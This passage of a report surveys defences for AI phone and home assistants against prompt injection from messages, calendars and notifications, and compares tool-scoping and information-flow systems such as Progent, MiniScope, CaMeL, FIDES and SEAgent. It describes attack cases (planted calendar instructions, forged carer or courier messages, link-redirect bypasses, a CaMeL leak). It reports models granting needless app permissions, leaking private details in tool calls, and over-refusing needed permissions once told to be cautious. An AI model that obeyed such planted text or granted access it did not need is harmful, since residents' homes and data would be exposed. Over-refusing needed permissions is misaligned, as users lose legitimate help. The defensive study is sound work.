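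Some rules let a notification's sender control more than when an action runs. If a shortcut reads a notification aloud, the sender chooses the words. Apple's shortcuts can also include a step called Use Model, which passes content to a language model and uses its answer in later steps. If a user passed a stranger's message to that step, the stranger could influence the arguments of the next action, though the shortcut would still contain only the actions the user put in it.

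### Which needs require a model to read the message

Triggers matter most to people who can't easily use a phone at the right moment. A deaf resident may want the lamps to flash when someone rings the bell. A resident who can't use their hands gets little from a suggestion they have to tap. Drivers, night-shift workers and people who are asleep can miss an urgent alert. In *iPhone shortcuts automation IF receiving message in notification center THEN play music*, Gerard5908 (2025) asked Apple's forum how to make an iPhone play music whenever a security app reported "Door is open", because the notification alone was too easy to miss.

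None of these people needs a model to read a message. The doorbell and the leak sensor send signals with fixed meanings, and Gerard's rule checks only for the app's name and a set phrase. A ban on all triggers would deny them useful help to prevent an attack that their rules already block.

A model becomes useful when nobody can predict the wording. No list of phrases would reliably catch both a school nurse's "please ring me about Sam" and a neighbour's "there's water coming through my ceiling". A model with no tools could label each message urgent or not urgent, and ordinary software could make the phone ring for the urgent ones. A stranger who fooled the model could wake the residents at night but couldn't open a window.

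The hardest case is a disabled resident who relies on visiting carers and can't get to the door. A message can't prove who is outside, so it shouldn't unlock the door. A model that could interpret any wording would be convenient, because the carers change from week to week and each announces their arrival differently, but it wouldn't solve this problem. The resident could give each carer a digital key for their shift, or approve each visit by voice. Both take some organising, and a designer should make them easy before telling this resident that messages can't open the door.

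### Three tests for a trigger

These distinctions give a designer three tests for any notification that might start an action:

1. Can ordinary software authenticate the source? A paired sensor, a known app or an email that passes DMARC may qualify, but a name in the text never does.
2. Does the action depend on a typed value or on free text? A typed value comes from a limited set, such as wet or dry, a temperature or a time. Checking an authenticated notice for a set phrase also produces a typed value, yes or no, provided the rest of the text goes no further.
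3. Did the user fix the action in advance, including the device or person it affects?

A notification that passes all three tests may start its action, as long as the household would accept that action at any time an outsider might trigger it. If a notification fails any test, the assistant should only display it, read it out or offer a suggestion. A model with no other tools can prepare the suggestion. Making the phone ring counts as a more noticeable way of displaying the message.

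| Notification | Authenticated source? | Typed value? | Fixed action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's text from an unfamiliar number | No | No | No | Display it, perhaps with a porch-light button |
| Delivery app's "arriving" notice | Yes, the app | Yes, after the phrase check | Yes, turn on the porch light | Start |
| Leak sensor's signal | Yes, a paired device | Yes, wet or dry | Yes, close the water valve | Start |
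| Changed calendar invitation | Sometimes | The time, but not the title | Only if the user wrote a rule | Move a reminder, suggest anything else |
| Bank's login code | Possibly | Yes, six digits | Possibly | Fill it in after a tap, never forward it |

The courier and the delivery app may be reporting the same parcel. The app's notice is allowed to start the action because the residents chose the app, the phrase and the light. If the notice also includes a note from the driver, the rule should ignore that note.

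A false alarm from the leak sensor would interrupt somebody's shower, but the residents could reopen the valve. IFTTT's *Aqara Home for RU to Android SMS integrations* offers a service that turns a water sensor's signal into a text message, which helps a person who is away from home. If the text also triggered the valve, a forged text might do the same, so the valve should respond to the sensor's own signal.

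A rule should treat the parts of a calendar invitation separately. If the user has approved the organiser, the rule could move the user's reminder to an hour before the new start time. It should pass on nothing from the title or description, because researchers have hidden instructions in a title. The start time also gives the organiser some influence. For example, if the user's morning alarm depended on the time of the first meeting, an organiser could wake the user at 4 a.m., so the rule should accept only times within a range the user has set.

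A rule for handling the bank's code can pass all three tests and still be unsafe. Suppose the user has a rule that forwards all codes to a shared family inbox. The source is genuine, the code is a typed value and the action is fixed. But a thief who has stolen the user's password can make the bank send a code at any moment, and could log in if they also have access to that inbox. Forwarding a code is harmful if an outsider can choose when it happens. It is safer for the assistant to fill in the code only on the bank's own page, when the user has it open and taps to agree.

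Android's redaction of codes in notifications won't always keep them from the assistant, because Google allows the phone's default assistant, like its default texting and calling apps, to request access to the text messages themselves.

### Schedules, automatic replies and "handle whatever comes in"

A ban on notification triggers would not have blocked the evening task planted in Gemini, nor would it block many schedules that users set up themselves. OpenClaw's documentation, for example, suggests a scheduled job that checks the inbox every 30 minutes. An outsider who writes to that inbox can't choose exactly when the job reads the message, but the wait is only 15 minutes on average. A designer should therefore apply the tests to what a scheduled run reads as well as to what starts it. A morning summary of new messages is fine if the run can only report to the user.

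Reviewers also need to know which schedules exist. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that its monitoring now uses ordinary automation jobs, each with its own schedule and prompt, and gives a command that lists them all, including disabled ones. The residents should check such a list for jobs that read messages and can also operate devices.

Automatic replies are safest when the user writes them. "I'm driving and will answer later" is a fixed action, and the user can limit it to known contacts so that a burglar doesn't learn that they are out. A reply written by a model is riskier because the person messaging the user chooses the question and receives the answer. If the model can see the calendar, "When would be a good time to call round?" might lead it to reveal when the user will be away that week. A model that replies automatically should either have no access to private information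 or only draft replies for the user to send.

Automatic replies should also be able to go only to the person who sent the original message. According to OpenClaw, agents with access to its messaging tool can, by default, send messages across different conversations and chat services, so a message in one chat could lead the agent to write to somebody in another. Users can restrict this.

The most difficult instruction is "handle whatever comes in". The user has given permission, and a designer might reasonably object to overruling an adult's decision about their own home. But the user gave that permission before seeing the messages, trusting the assistant's judgement, which the people who write the messages can manipulate. Under this instruction, the courier's "please let me in" looks like the kind of task the user delegated.

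Google's travel spreadsheet is a better model for such orders because it uses one kind of email and puts the details in one place. It still fails two of the tests if Spark accepts any email that looks like a booking and copies free text from it. A stranger could add a false hotel to the itinerary, along with an instruction that Spark might read during a later task. The user could reduce the danger by having Spark accept emails only from the airline's address and copy only the date, time and flight number.

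An assistant could help users turn a broad instruction into rules like this. It could ask which kinds of message the user expects, propose a fixed action for each, and ask the user to approve the rules before it reads anything from outside. Messages that fit no rule would wait for the user, who could add another rule if the same kind kept arriving.

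## Narrowing the tools to the task in hand

Rules about triggers control when a run starts, but they don't limit what the assistant can do during it. Suppose a resident says, "Tell the courier I'm home and turn on the porch light." The assistant only needs to send one message and turn on one light. If it also has tools for the calendar, the heating and the window, a planted instruction that reaches the model could make it use those as well.

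### Why no single list suits every request

An assistant that has every tool in every run violates the principle of least privilege, because most of its authority is unrelated to the task. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of a user who only wants an email summarized. If the assistant can also send, forward and delete emails while it reads an attacker's message, the only protection left is that the model may refuse the attacker's instructions. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues for prevention instead, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

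Giving an agent tools it doesn't need is also a problem when nobody is attacking. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a more powerful tool than the task needs, and that safety training doesn't reliably prevent this.

A shorter fixed list doesn't solve this, because the tools an assistant needs change with each request. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) counted between 32 and 247 functions in each of ten popular apps, so nobody could write a list for every combination a user might ask for.

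It isn't always clear from a request which tools the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice emailed. The agent has to read the email, which is untrusted text, to find out that the job involves posting on Slack.

### Ways to narrow a run

The coarsest method is to grant the assistant access to named apps for one session, which Android's newer consent step could support. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, MiniScope copies the user's existing permissions into a temporary record when a conversation starts. If the assistant needs more access, the user can allow it once, for the session, always or not at all. Only "always" changes the permanent record, and MiniScope discards the temporary one when the session ends.

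A MiniScope session lasts for a whole conversation, which can contain several runs. That is too long for grants to last in a home. If grants had ended with each run in the calendar attack on Gemini, the user's "thank you" would have started a run with no home tools.

A finer method is to expose only the tools that the request needs. Before the model reads anything from outside, the software gives it the user's request and a description of each tool, asks which ones the task requires, and removes the rest. The software must also refuse calls to removed tools, in case the model tries to use them anyway. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools to expose but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

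Limiting the arguments that the remaining tools accept narrows them further. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without sharing a password. An OAuth permission typically covers a type of action, such as making transfers. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose authorising only the particular operation the task implies, such as transferring $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that without this, the service cannot distinguish that transfer from any other the permission covers. A household could similarly limit messages to one contact, heating to a range of temperatures and purchases to a maximum sum.

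Software can also rewrite tool-call arguments that reveal more than the task needs. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three older models 20 everyday tasks and found needless private details in 81 to 88 per cent of their tool calls. Even when told to protect privacy, the models included such details in 36 to 76 per cent of calls. In one example, a user wants the weather near their oncologist, and the assistant sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. Blocking the call would lose the forecast, so ToolMinimize replaces the address with "New York, NY".

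Permissions should also expire. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from removing authority after its use, and an assistant that checks every call perfectly can still keep permissions it no longer needs. The software can give a permission a maximum number of uses and a deadline, then delete it when either is reached. For example, a permission to send one message within two minutes can't be used by an instruction that arrives an hour later.

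The strongest separation is to read in one run and act in another. If a resident wants the courier's delivery time in the calendar, a reading run receives the message but has no tools that change anything. It returns a date and time, and ordinary software rejects any other kind of answer. A second run then creates the event without receiving the message. OpenClaw's email reader is half of this design, but Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all controlled access to files at the same privilege level that processed incoming text. A false time can still get through, so separate runs suit tasks where a wrong value does little harm.

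### Who decides what a run needs

To set the limits for each request, researchers have tried using a model, the services' own documentation, and labels that people assign to the tools.

In Progent, a model writes the policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls with particular arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary software checks every call, applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks anything that matches no rule. The model bases the first policy on the user's request and the list of tools. After a tool call, it can propose a new policy that reflects what the agent has learned.

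An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, replacing P with P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but any other change is an expansion and needs approval. With Alice's to-do list, adding the Slack tool is an expansion, while later restricting it to one recipient is a narrowing.

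MiniScope uses the OAuth permissions that services publish, each of which covers a group of functions. The assistant first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the set of permissions that allows every planned call and minimises Σ cost(v) · x(v), where cost(v) is the weight given to permission v, and x(v) is 1 if the set includes v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver is necessary because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 functions are available through more than one permission. The user approves any new permissions, and a separate checker holds the real credentials and refuses any call outside the approved permissions.

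MiniScope weights each permission by the number of functions it allows. This is easy to compute but a poor measure of danger, because deleting a mailbox counts the same as reading one label. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the smallest set of permissions may also not be unique. An assistant might find a meeting time by reading either the whole calendar or the whole inbox, and counting functions is not a good way to choose between them.

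Risk-aware causal gating, the method that Iyer and Suresh Babu propose, addresses danger directly. People label each tool in advance with its risk, the facts it needs, the facts it produces and the facts that authorise its use. Sending an email, for example, requires the fact "recipient confirmed". Software searches for a sequence of tools that completes the task with the lowest score:

score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

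A low-risk tool adds 0 to the risk total, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The setting λ determines how much longer a sequence of tools the software will accept to avoid a risky one. At each step the model receives only the next tools in the sequence, and a risky tool stays hidden until the facts that authorise its use are present. If no trusted tool can establish a missing fact, the software stops and asks the user.

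Labelling takes work, but asking a model to choose the permissions instead may be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the services' permission lists and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The commercial models found it in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and the open-weight models in 20 to 34 per cent. Models did much better at writing Progent's policies, probably because those tests involved fewer tools and Progent also checks the arguments.

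### When outside text can change the limits

Each system has a point at which a hostile message could influence the policy. Progent's first policy is safe because the model writes it before reading anything from outside, but later proposals are vulnerable because the model has read the results of tool calls by then. If an email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger and the model proposes allowing it, the solver can detect that the proposal would expand the agent's permissions. It can't determine whether the user wants this, so somebody still has to refuse the change.

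MiniScope depends on the user even more. Zhu and colleagues describe an email that invites the user to a film night and contains an attacker's instruction to delete the email after replying. The assistant adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly calculates the smallest set of permissions for the altered plan. The user then sees a request to send and delete emails, and has to notice that they only asked for a reply.

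Causal gating fails if outside text can set an authorising fact. In the researchers' test environment, the tool that reads an email also marks the recipient as confirmed. The researchers specify that this confirmation comes from verified data or the user, never from the email's wording. If a household's assistant omitted that restriction, a courier's message could authorise the assistant's reply to it.

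It is safer to set the maximum authority before the model reads anything from outside, and then only lower it unless the user agrees to raise it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for programming agents. A model predicts what the task needs before it can see any of the project's files, and software turns that prediction into a limit. When the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent can receive only authority that falls within the limit.

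### Security gained and tasks lost

| System | Test | Success of attacks | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Task success roughly unchanged |
| Progent | ASB | Fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Task success roughly unchanged |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real apps | Not measured | 1–6% more running time |
| MiniScope | Simulation of three months of Gmail use | Not measured | Approval needed for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's caution |
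| Causal gating, λ = 2 | RiskGate | Fell from 100% with all tools visible to 0% | No tasks lost |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | RiskGate | 0% | 11% of tasks lost |

AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. Both plant hostile instructions in the results of tool calls. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first policy fixed, 2.5 per cent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. That fell to 1.0 per cent when they allowed updates, even with automatic approval, and to zero with human review. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

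These results are the best evidence that task-specific limits work, but they have gaps. In every AgentDojo task, Progent's policy allowed harmless-looking tools that only read data, so the test barely examined limits on what an assistant can read. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the policy, such as a message that persuades an agent to choose one product over another. Newer models resist attacks better on their own, but Progent still helps. It cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

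The perfect score for causal gating is less impressive than it looks, because the main test on RiskGate's 182 tasks uses a simple program that obeys a planted instruction whenever the necessary tool is visible. Hiding the tool therefore guarantees that the attack fails. A version that selected tools by need but ignored risk let through 25 per cent of attacks, which is the share of tasks that the researchers had written with a dangerous shortcut. Seven real models produced the same figures. When the researchers let the attacker forge the authorising fact, the attack success rate rose from zero to 25 per cent. The test confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but not that people will label real tools correctly.

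Its results at the lower setting, λ = 0.5, show that caution can also block legitimate tasks. The software ranked a short route through a risky tool above a longer one that obtained authorisation first. It then withheld the risky tool, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

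In MiniScope, which gives no figure for attacks, Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised features needed. They found six connectors that requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could use 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was described as read-only. Someone judging an assistant could make the same comparison without running any attacks.

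### Predicting what the user would allow

Narrow limits produce more requests for approval, and people who get too many stop reading them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could predict people's answers. They asked 205 participants to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. A language model then predicted each person's further decisions from their earlier ones, aided by a method that uses the choices of similar people.

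The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time. At 20 decisions a day, that would mean about three mistakes. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when the software predicted only if it was confident and left the other decisions open. Accuracy was lowest, at 66.9 per cent, for people the software had no data on, but a history of one to four requests improved it by 10.8 per cent.

Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so even a perfect predictor of their choices would reproduce those mistakes. The study was also about sharing data, so its accuracy figures don't apply to actions such as opening a window. A permission screen could reasonably use a prediction to choose which option to suggest, but a prediction is a weak basis for granting access that the user has never considered.

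### Why an agent should not press "Allow"

An assistant that operates a phone's screen may meet permission requests in the middle of a task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond. The researchers inserted an imitation permission dialog at the third step of 67 tasks in five Android apps. Each model did each task with four kinds of request, from one that the task needed to one that was unnecessary and risky, for a total of 1,072 trials. In one case, while the assistant was setting an alarm, the clock app asked for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Three independent experts checked which requests an assistant should allow.

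No attacker was involved, and the dialogs stated openly which permission each app was requesting. The models still granted between a quarter and two thirds of the needless requests. The researchers then told the models to identify the task, consider whether it strictly required the permission, and deny the request if it didn't.

| Model | Needless requests granted | The same, after instructions | Needed requests granted | The same, after instructions |
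|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 16.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 31.8% |

The instructions almost stopped the models from granting unnecessary permissions, but they also made the models refuse most of the permissions that the tasks needed. An alarm, for example, needs permission to send notifications. Other prompts worked well for particular models and apps, but none worked well for all.

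The models' decisions also depended on the app's name and the surrounding task, neither of which should have mattered. During calendar tasks, the models granted 26 of 32 requests from the calendar app, but none when the researchers changed only the app's name in the dialog to PiMusic, a music player. Qwen refused all ten requests of one kind while working in the music app, then granted 13 of 14 identical requests while working in the calendar.

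The study used artificial dialogs, one agent framework and models that companies have since replaced, so current rates may be lower. But the model would still have conflicting roles, because the dialog blocks its task and pressing "Allow" is usually the quickest way past it. The model that carries out a task should therefore never answer a permission request on the user's behalf. Software should detect the dialog, pause the run and pass the request to the user. If nobody answers, the permission stays off and the assistant reports that it couldn't finish. Android's screen-control framework already keeps assistants away from the system's own permission dialogs, but apps can display their own consent screens, which a designer would have to handle separately.

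### From 16 tools to two calls

The porch-light request shows how these methods work together. Suppose the household's assistant has 16 tools. It can read and send messages, make calls, look up contacts, search the web, save a memory and create a schedule. It can read the calendar and create, edit or delete events. It can also set the lights and heating, lock the door, and open or close the window. It has no tool for unlocking the door because the residents have withheld that permission.

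| Step | What the software does | What the run could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Loads the household's list | Use any of the 16 tools |
| 2. Choose tools | Gives a model only the request and the tool descriptions | Message anyone, set any light |
| 3. Fix the targets | Fills in one conversation and one lamp | Send the courier any text, change the porch light |
| 4. Fix the values | Sets the text to "I'm home" and the light to "on" | Make two particular calls |
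| 5. Add expiry | Allows each call once, within two minutes | Make those two calls, then nothing |

The third step is the hardest because the resident said "the courier" rather than giving a name or number. If the resident has just listened to a message, ordinary software can use the messaging app's identifier for that conversation, so a phone number written inside the message has no effect. If two conversations are plausible, the resident should pick one. Letting the model read the messages to identify the courier would bring untrusted text into the run and favor whichever sender most convincingly claimed to be delivering a parcel.

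The resident might prefer to have the model write the message. Limiting the message's length wouldn't make this safe, since even a short message can contain an alarm code. But the model has not read the calendar, the assistant's memory or any messages during this run, so it has little to reveal beyond what the resident said.

Suppose the courier replies, "Great, could you open the window so I can pass it in?" The assistant can display or read out the reply, but the reply cannot add the window tool to the run. Both permissions have expired, and neither covered the window. If the resident then says, "Yes, open it," the software builds a new policy from the resident's words, and the household's approval rule for the window applies.

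## Enforcing limits outside the model

Limiting which tools the assistant can use does not help when a task requires both reading a stranger's message and using a tool that could do harm. If a resident says, "Read the courier's message and answer it," the assistant needs a tool for sending texts, and the message could influence what it sends and to whom. A designer can try to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and can also write rules in ordinary code that limit what the assistant can do if the model follows those instructions anyway.

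### What each defence can guarantee

Developers can lower the chance that an injection succeeds by training the model to disregard instructions in outside text. They can also run a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to recognise attacks, on everything the model is about to read. A third technique, spotlighting, puts tags around outside text to mark it as untrusted. Apple recommends spotlighting to app developers but describes it as probabilistic, because an attacker may be able to word an injection to cancel the tags' effect.

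Tests of a model-based defence show only how often it stopped the attacks that were tried. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a monitor that refuses 99 per cent of unauthorised actions still leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to find, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly. Retraining a classifier on known attacks helps only until the attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites injections until they get past a defence, can be run again on the retrained classifier.

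Limits outside the model still matter, even though recent models resist standard attacks very well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5, and none succeeded even without outside protection, but they warn against treating this as general immunity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

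A rule in ordinary code can block a tool call regardless of what the model has read. Apple's framework for building agents lets a developer attach a check that always runs after the model outputs a tool call and before the tool runs. If the check fails, the tool does not run. Apple advises developers to start with rules like this because they are easier to audit. But the guarantee covers only what the rule can test. A check that receives "send message" and a phone number can't determine whether the resident or the courier chose the number.

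### Google's three checks on incoming text

Google combines both approaches. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives the example of a user who asks why an electricity bill was so high. Gemini searches the user's email for old bills and visits the electricity company's website, and either could contain planted instructions. Three checks apply:

1. Classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the planner, the part of Gemini that decides what to do.
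2. As Gemini reads the content, checks within the model look for signs of an injection and help it treat the content as information rather than instructions.
3. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

Google added the link rules because no detector catches every injection. Even if the first two checks fail, the rules can stop Gemini from leaking a user's details through an attacker's link. They would not stop an instruction to open a window, which needs no link. Google has a separate Action Safety Agent to check consequential actions.

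Google's own account gives no failure rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each layer contributes. It doesn't list phone notifications among the things the classifiers scan, and it doesn't mention redirects, which SafeBreach used to get past an earlier check on links. A reviewer should test how the system handles both notifications and redirects.

### How labels follow the data

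To determine whose words led to a tool call, software has to keep track of where data came from. Information-flow control does this with provenance labels, which are marks, kept outside the model, that record the source of each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a version for assistants that works in three steps:

1. Software labels data as it arrives. A resident's request is trusted, and a text message from outside is untrusted. A second label lists the people who may read the data.
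2. Software carries the labels through every operation. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two private sources may go only to people who could read both.
3. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a policy. It refuses a consequential call, such as unlocking a door, if untrusted data could have influenced either the choice of tool or its arguments. It also refuses to send data to anyone who may not read it.

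Suppose only residents Ana and Ben can read the alarm instructions, and only Ana and the courier can read the chat between them. A text based on both sources may go only to people who can read both, which here means only Ana. The assistant therefore can't send the courier anything that draws on the alarm instructions, even if the courier's message leads the model to attempt it.

A system has to check both the tool the assistant chooses and the arguments it passes, because an attacker can target either. Apple calls an attack on the choice of tool action poisoning, such as when a resident asks for a summary and the assistant unlocks the door. An attack on the arguments is called data poisoning, such as when the resident asks the assistant to text Ben and the message goes to a stranger.

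The second step is difficult with language models. In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs affect an output, but nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context led to its answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. This is safe, but one message from a stranger makes all the model's later decisions untrusted. The main systems avoid this problem by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that makes the decisions.

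### CaMeL, which plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on a design that Willison proposed two years earlier. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that DeepMind found in Willison's own design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

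In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. Outside text can supply values to the program but can't add steps to it. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from. The record would show that the address came from the notes, and a policy could require the user's approval unless the address was already trusted.

Assistants complete fewer tasks with this protection, although estimates of the loss vary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL originally completed 67 per cent of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adaptation may explain part of CaMeL's low score.

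In a separate test of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But the researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching these policies on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

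Researchers have also found ways around CaMeL. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested it in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the right plan, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message and got access. A policy requiring a trusted ID would have prevented this but also blocked the owner's genuine request. The household could avoid the problem by keeping IDs in its own list of people and never taking them from messages.

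Another weakness appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. An instruction planted in the database didn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator copied the database's text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. Their fix sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a broader test with five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix.

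CaMeL's record of where data came from also has gaps. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) credits it with full control of data flow, but Garby and colleagues found a way for a program to copy a secret into a value that CaMeL labels public. Suppose the secret is whether the residents are away. A program starts by setting A and B to true. If the residents are away, it sets A to false. If A is still true, it sets B to false. B ends up true only when the residents are away, so it reveals the secret. When they are away, the program skips the line that changes B, so CaMeL never marks B as secret. An outsider would struggle to exploit this, since the model that writes the program doesn't read outside text.

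Garby and colleagues built an alternative, LLMbda, and proved its security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. In the banking tests, an agent built with LLMbda kept its controls on and matched the completion rate of CaMeL running without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### FIDES, which hides only what it must

Costa and colleagues' own system, Microsoft's FIDES, gives the planning model more information. The model plans one step at a time and receives the results of tool calls, except for any part that would make its context less trusted. Software stores that part in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential tool calls.

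FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an injection, so a policy may let it influence an action. This works well for checking whether an email contains a meeting request before creating a calendar event. It would be a mistake for unlocking the front door, because a burglar could get in if injected text made the model answer "yes".

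With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. Completion rates across the benchmark's four groups of tasks fell from 70–99 per cent for the unprotected agent to 41–59 per cent. A better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the rate for travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

The perfect security score depends on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A household can't know which fields an attacker will use, so it should distrust every field an outsider can write in. Doing so may block more legitimate tasks.

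Labels also have to last as long as the data. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stored a confidential forecast and put it in a report three days later. FIDES had lost track of the forecast's source when the first session ended. Source labels can be lost in the same way when an assistant saves something to memory or sets a kitchen timer, whose label can carry an attacker's text into a later conversation. Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, saves the source along with the data. On their own set of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522, where 1 would mean no missed flows and no false alarms. But NeuroTaint analyses logs after the agent has acted, so it could help residents find out why their door opened but couldn't prevent it from opening.

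### SEAgent, which labels the tools

SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues propose, uses mandatory access control, meaning that a system applies its rules to every program whether or not the program cooperates. It labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. Each tool has five attributes:

- what it acts on (something local, external or physical)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
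- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results come from a trusted source
- whether its results are personal

A tool that unlocks a door would be physical and highly sensitive. A tool that reads text messages would return unfiltered content from outside.

During a run, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between the user, the agents and the tools. Before each call, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. After the assistant has read the courier's message, this rule would block it from unlocking the door, without any analysis of the text. None of the four published rules uses the "physical" attribute, but a household could add a rule that requires a resident's approval before any physical action that follows a message.

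The paths can run through several agents. In one example, a browser agent with hidden instructions told a smart lock agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent blocked the call because the path began with an unverified agent.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39 per cent to zero. In a separate test of ordinary tasks it raised two false alarms, both when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. These results are good but less informative than CaMeL's longer record, because outside tests of SEAgent still appear to be scarce.

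SEAgent also deals with the kind of delayed attack that worked on Gemini, in which a planted instruction took effect after the user said "thank you". It clears the agent's context and the graph after each run. If a later run needs information from an earlier one, SEAgent restores it together with its source, so the forbidden path reappears in the graph.

Some of SEAgent's defaults would be too loose for a home. It allows any call that matches no rule, so one missing rule or wrong label could leave the window unprotected. When it asks the user about a call, one option is "always allow this pattern". A resident who chose this once for an unlock command that followed a message would allow the same sequence for every later sender. Because the labels are attached to tools, SEAgent treats a text from a resident's partner the same as one from a stranger.

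### The courier's message, traced twice

Suppose the residents had given the assistant a tool for unlocking the front door. The courier writes, "I'm outside with your parcel, please open the door." The table shows how a system like FIDES would handle this message in two runs. In one, a resident asks for a summary. In the other, the resident asks the assistant to deal with new messages, and the planning model opens the text to find out what the courier wants.

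| Step | The resident asks for a summary | The text asks for the door to be opened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Summarise my new messages": trusted | "Deal with my new messages": trusted |
| Message arrives | Untrusted, stored in a variable | Untrusted, stored in a variable |
| A model reads it | The quarantined model writes a summary: untrusted | The planning model opens the variable: its whole context becomes untrusted |
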